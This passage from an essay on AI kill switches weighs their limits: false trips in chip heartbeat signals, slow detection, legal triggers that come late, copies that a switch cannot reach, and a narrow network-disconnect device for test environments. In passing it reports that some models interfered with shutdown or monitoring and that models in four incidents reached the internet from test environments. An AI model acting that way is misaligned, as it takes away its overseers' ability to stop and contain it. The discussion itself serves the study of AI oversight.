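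The drawback is false trips. A chip that needs a message every minute must receive 525,600 a year. If one message in a million goes missing, each chip stops about once every two years, and a data centre with 100,000 chips has about 144 stops a day. Designers could make the chips wait for three missing messages in a row, which would remove nearly all of these stops but add two minutes to a real shutdown. Waiting would not help in a long transmitter outage. A transmitter that works 99.99% of the time is down for 53 minutes a year, and any outage longer than three minutes stops every chip at once. The signal also has no effect on chips sold before designers added this feature.

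### A switch that is easier to prove than the AI

One reply to Byrnes is that engineers cannot predict what an AGI will do, but they know that it needs chips and electricity, and they understand both very well. They could build a switch with no network connection that cuts the power to a data centre. Because the switch is much simpler than the AI, they could prove that it works, and its reliability would then extend to the system it controls.

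The argument about proof is convincing, and it is the reasoning behind Darlington's separate shutdown systems. The lack of a network connection also matters, because some models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring. But a reliable switch does not make the AI system reliable, because a successful shutdown also depends on other conditions.

Detection is the weakest of these. The fourth incident Anthropic described happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. No switch could have helped in those seven months. A legal trigger can also come too late. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the bill would let the government act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A loss of control may come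 before any harm, but waiting for deaths or damage is like setting the vessel's trip above the pressure at which its steel fails.

The switch also has to reach every copy of the model. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall that stopping a system at one site is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that stopping it worldwide is almost impossible. He thinks local action would have been enough for the incidents so far. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Cutting the power to a data centre does not undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, such as starting a program on another company's server.

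A government order takes time because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and contact the company. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, losses would reach $100 million in ten minutes. An order might still stop a slower incident or prevent a second one, but for fast incidents only a switch that is automatic or controlled by the operator should count as a safeguard.

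Somebody also has to be willing to use the kill switch. Vermeer thinks the incentives are against this even where a switch is easy to build, because stopping a system costs its owner money and helps competitors. The proposed fine would change those incentives more for companies with less revenue. Its maximum of $20 million a day is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but about a third for one that earns $20 billion. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in advance "have no prayer". Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

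Shutting down an AI system can also do harm. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader shutdown may cause more disruption, and a model that thousands of companies use would stop for all of them at once, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco. Lieu says the bill provides for restrictions first and a shutdown only if they are not enough. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, but each restriction that fails delays the shutdown.

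Suppose a company notices 50% of dangerous incidents in time, decides to act on 80% of those, and can reach every copy of the AI system in 90% of the cases where it acts. A switch that always works would then prevent 36% of the harm. These figures are invented, and nobody has published measured ones. A developer who wants credit for a switch could start collecting them by running unannounced drills and recording how long each step takes.

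A kill switch with a much narrower job would be easier to justify. If a test environment is meant to have no internet access, a separate device could monitor its network cable and disconnect the cable as soon as any message went to an outside address. The device would need one simple measurement and no human decision, and stopping a test harms nobody. Engineers could test it thousands of times, and people other than those who configured the environment could install it. It might well have stopped the four incidents at Anthropic when the models first connected to the internet. It would not stop a released model from causing harm through connections the model is allowed to use.
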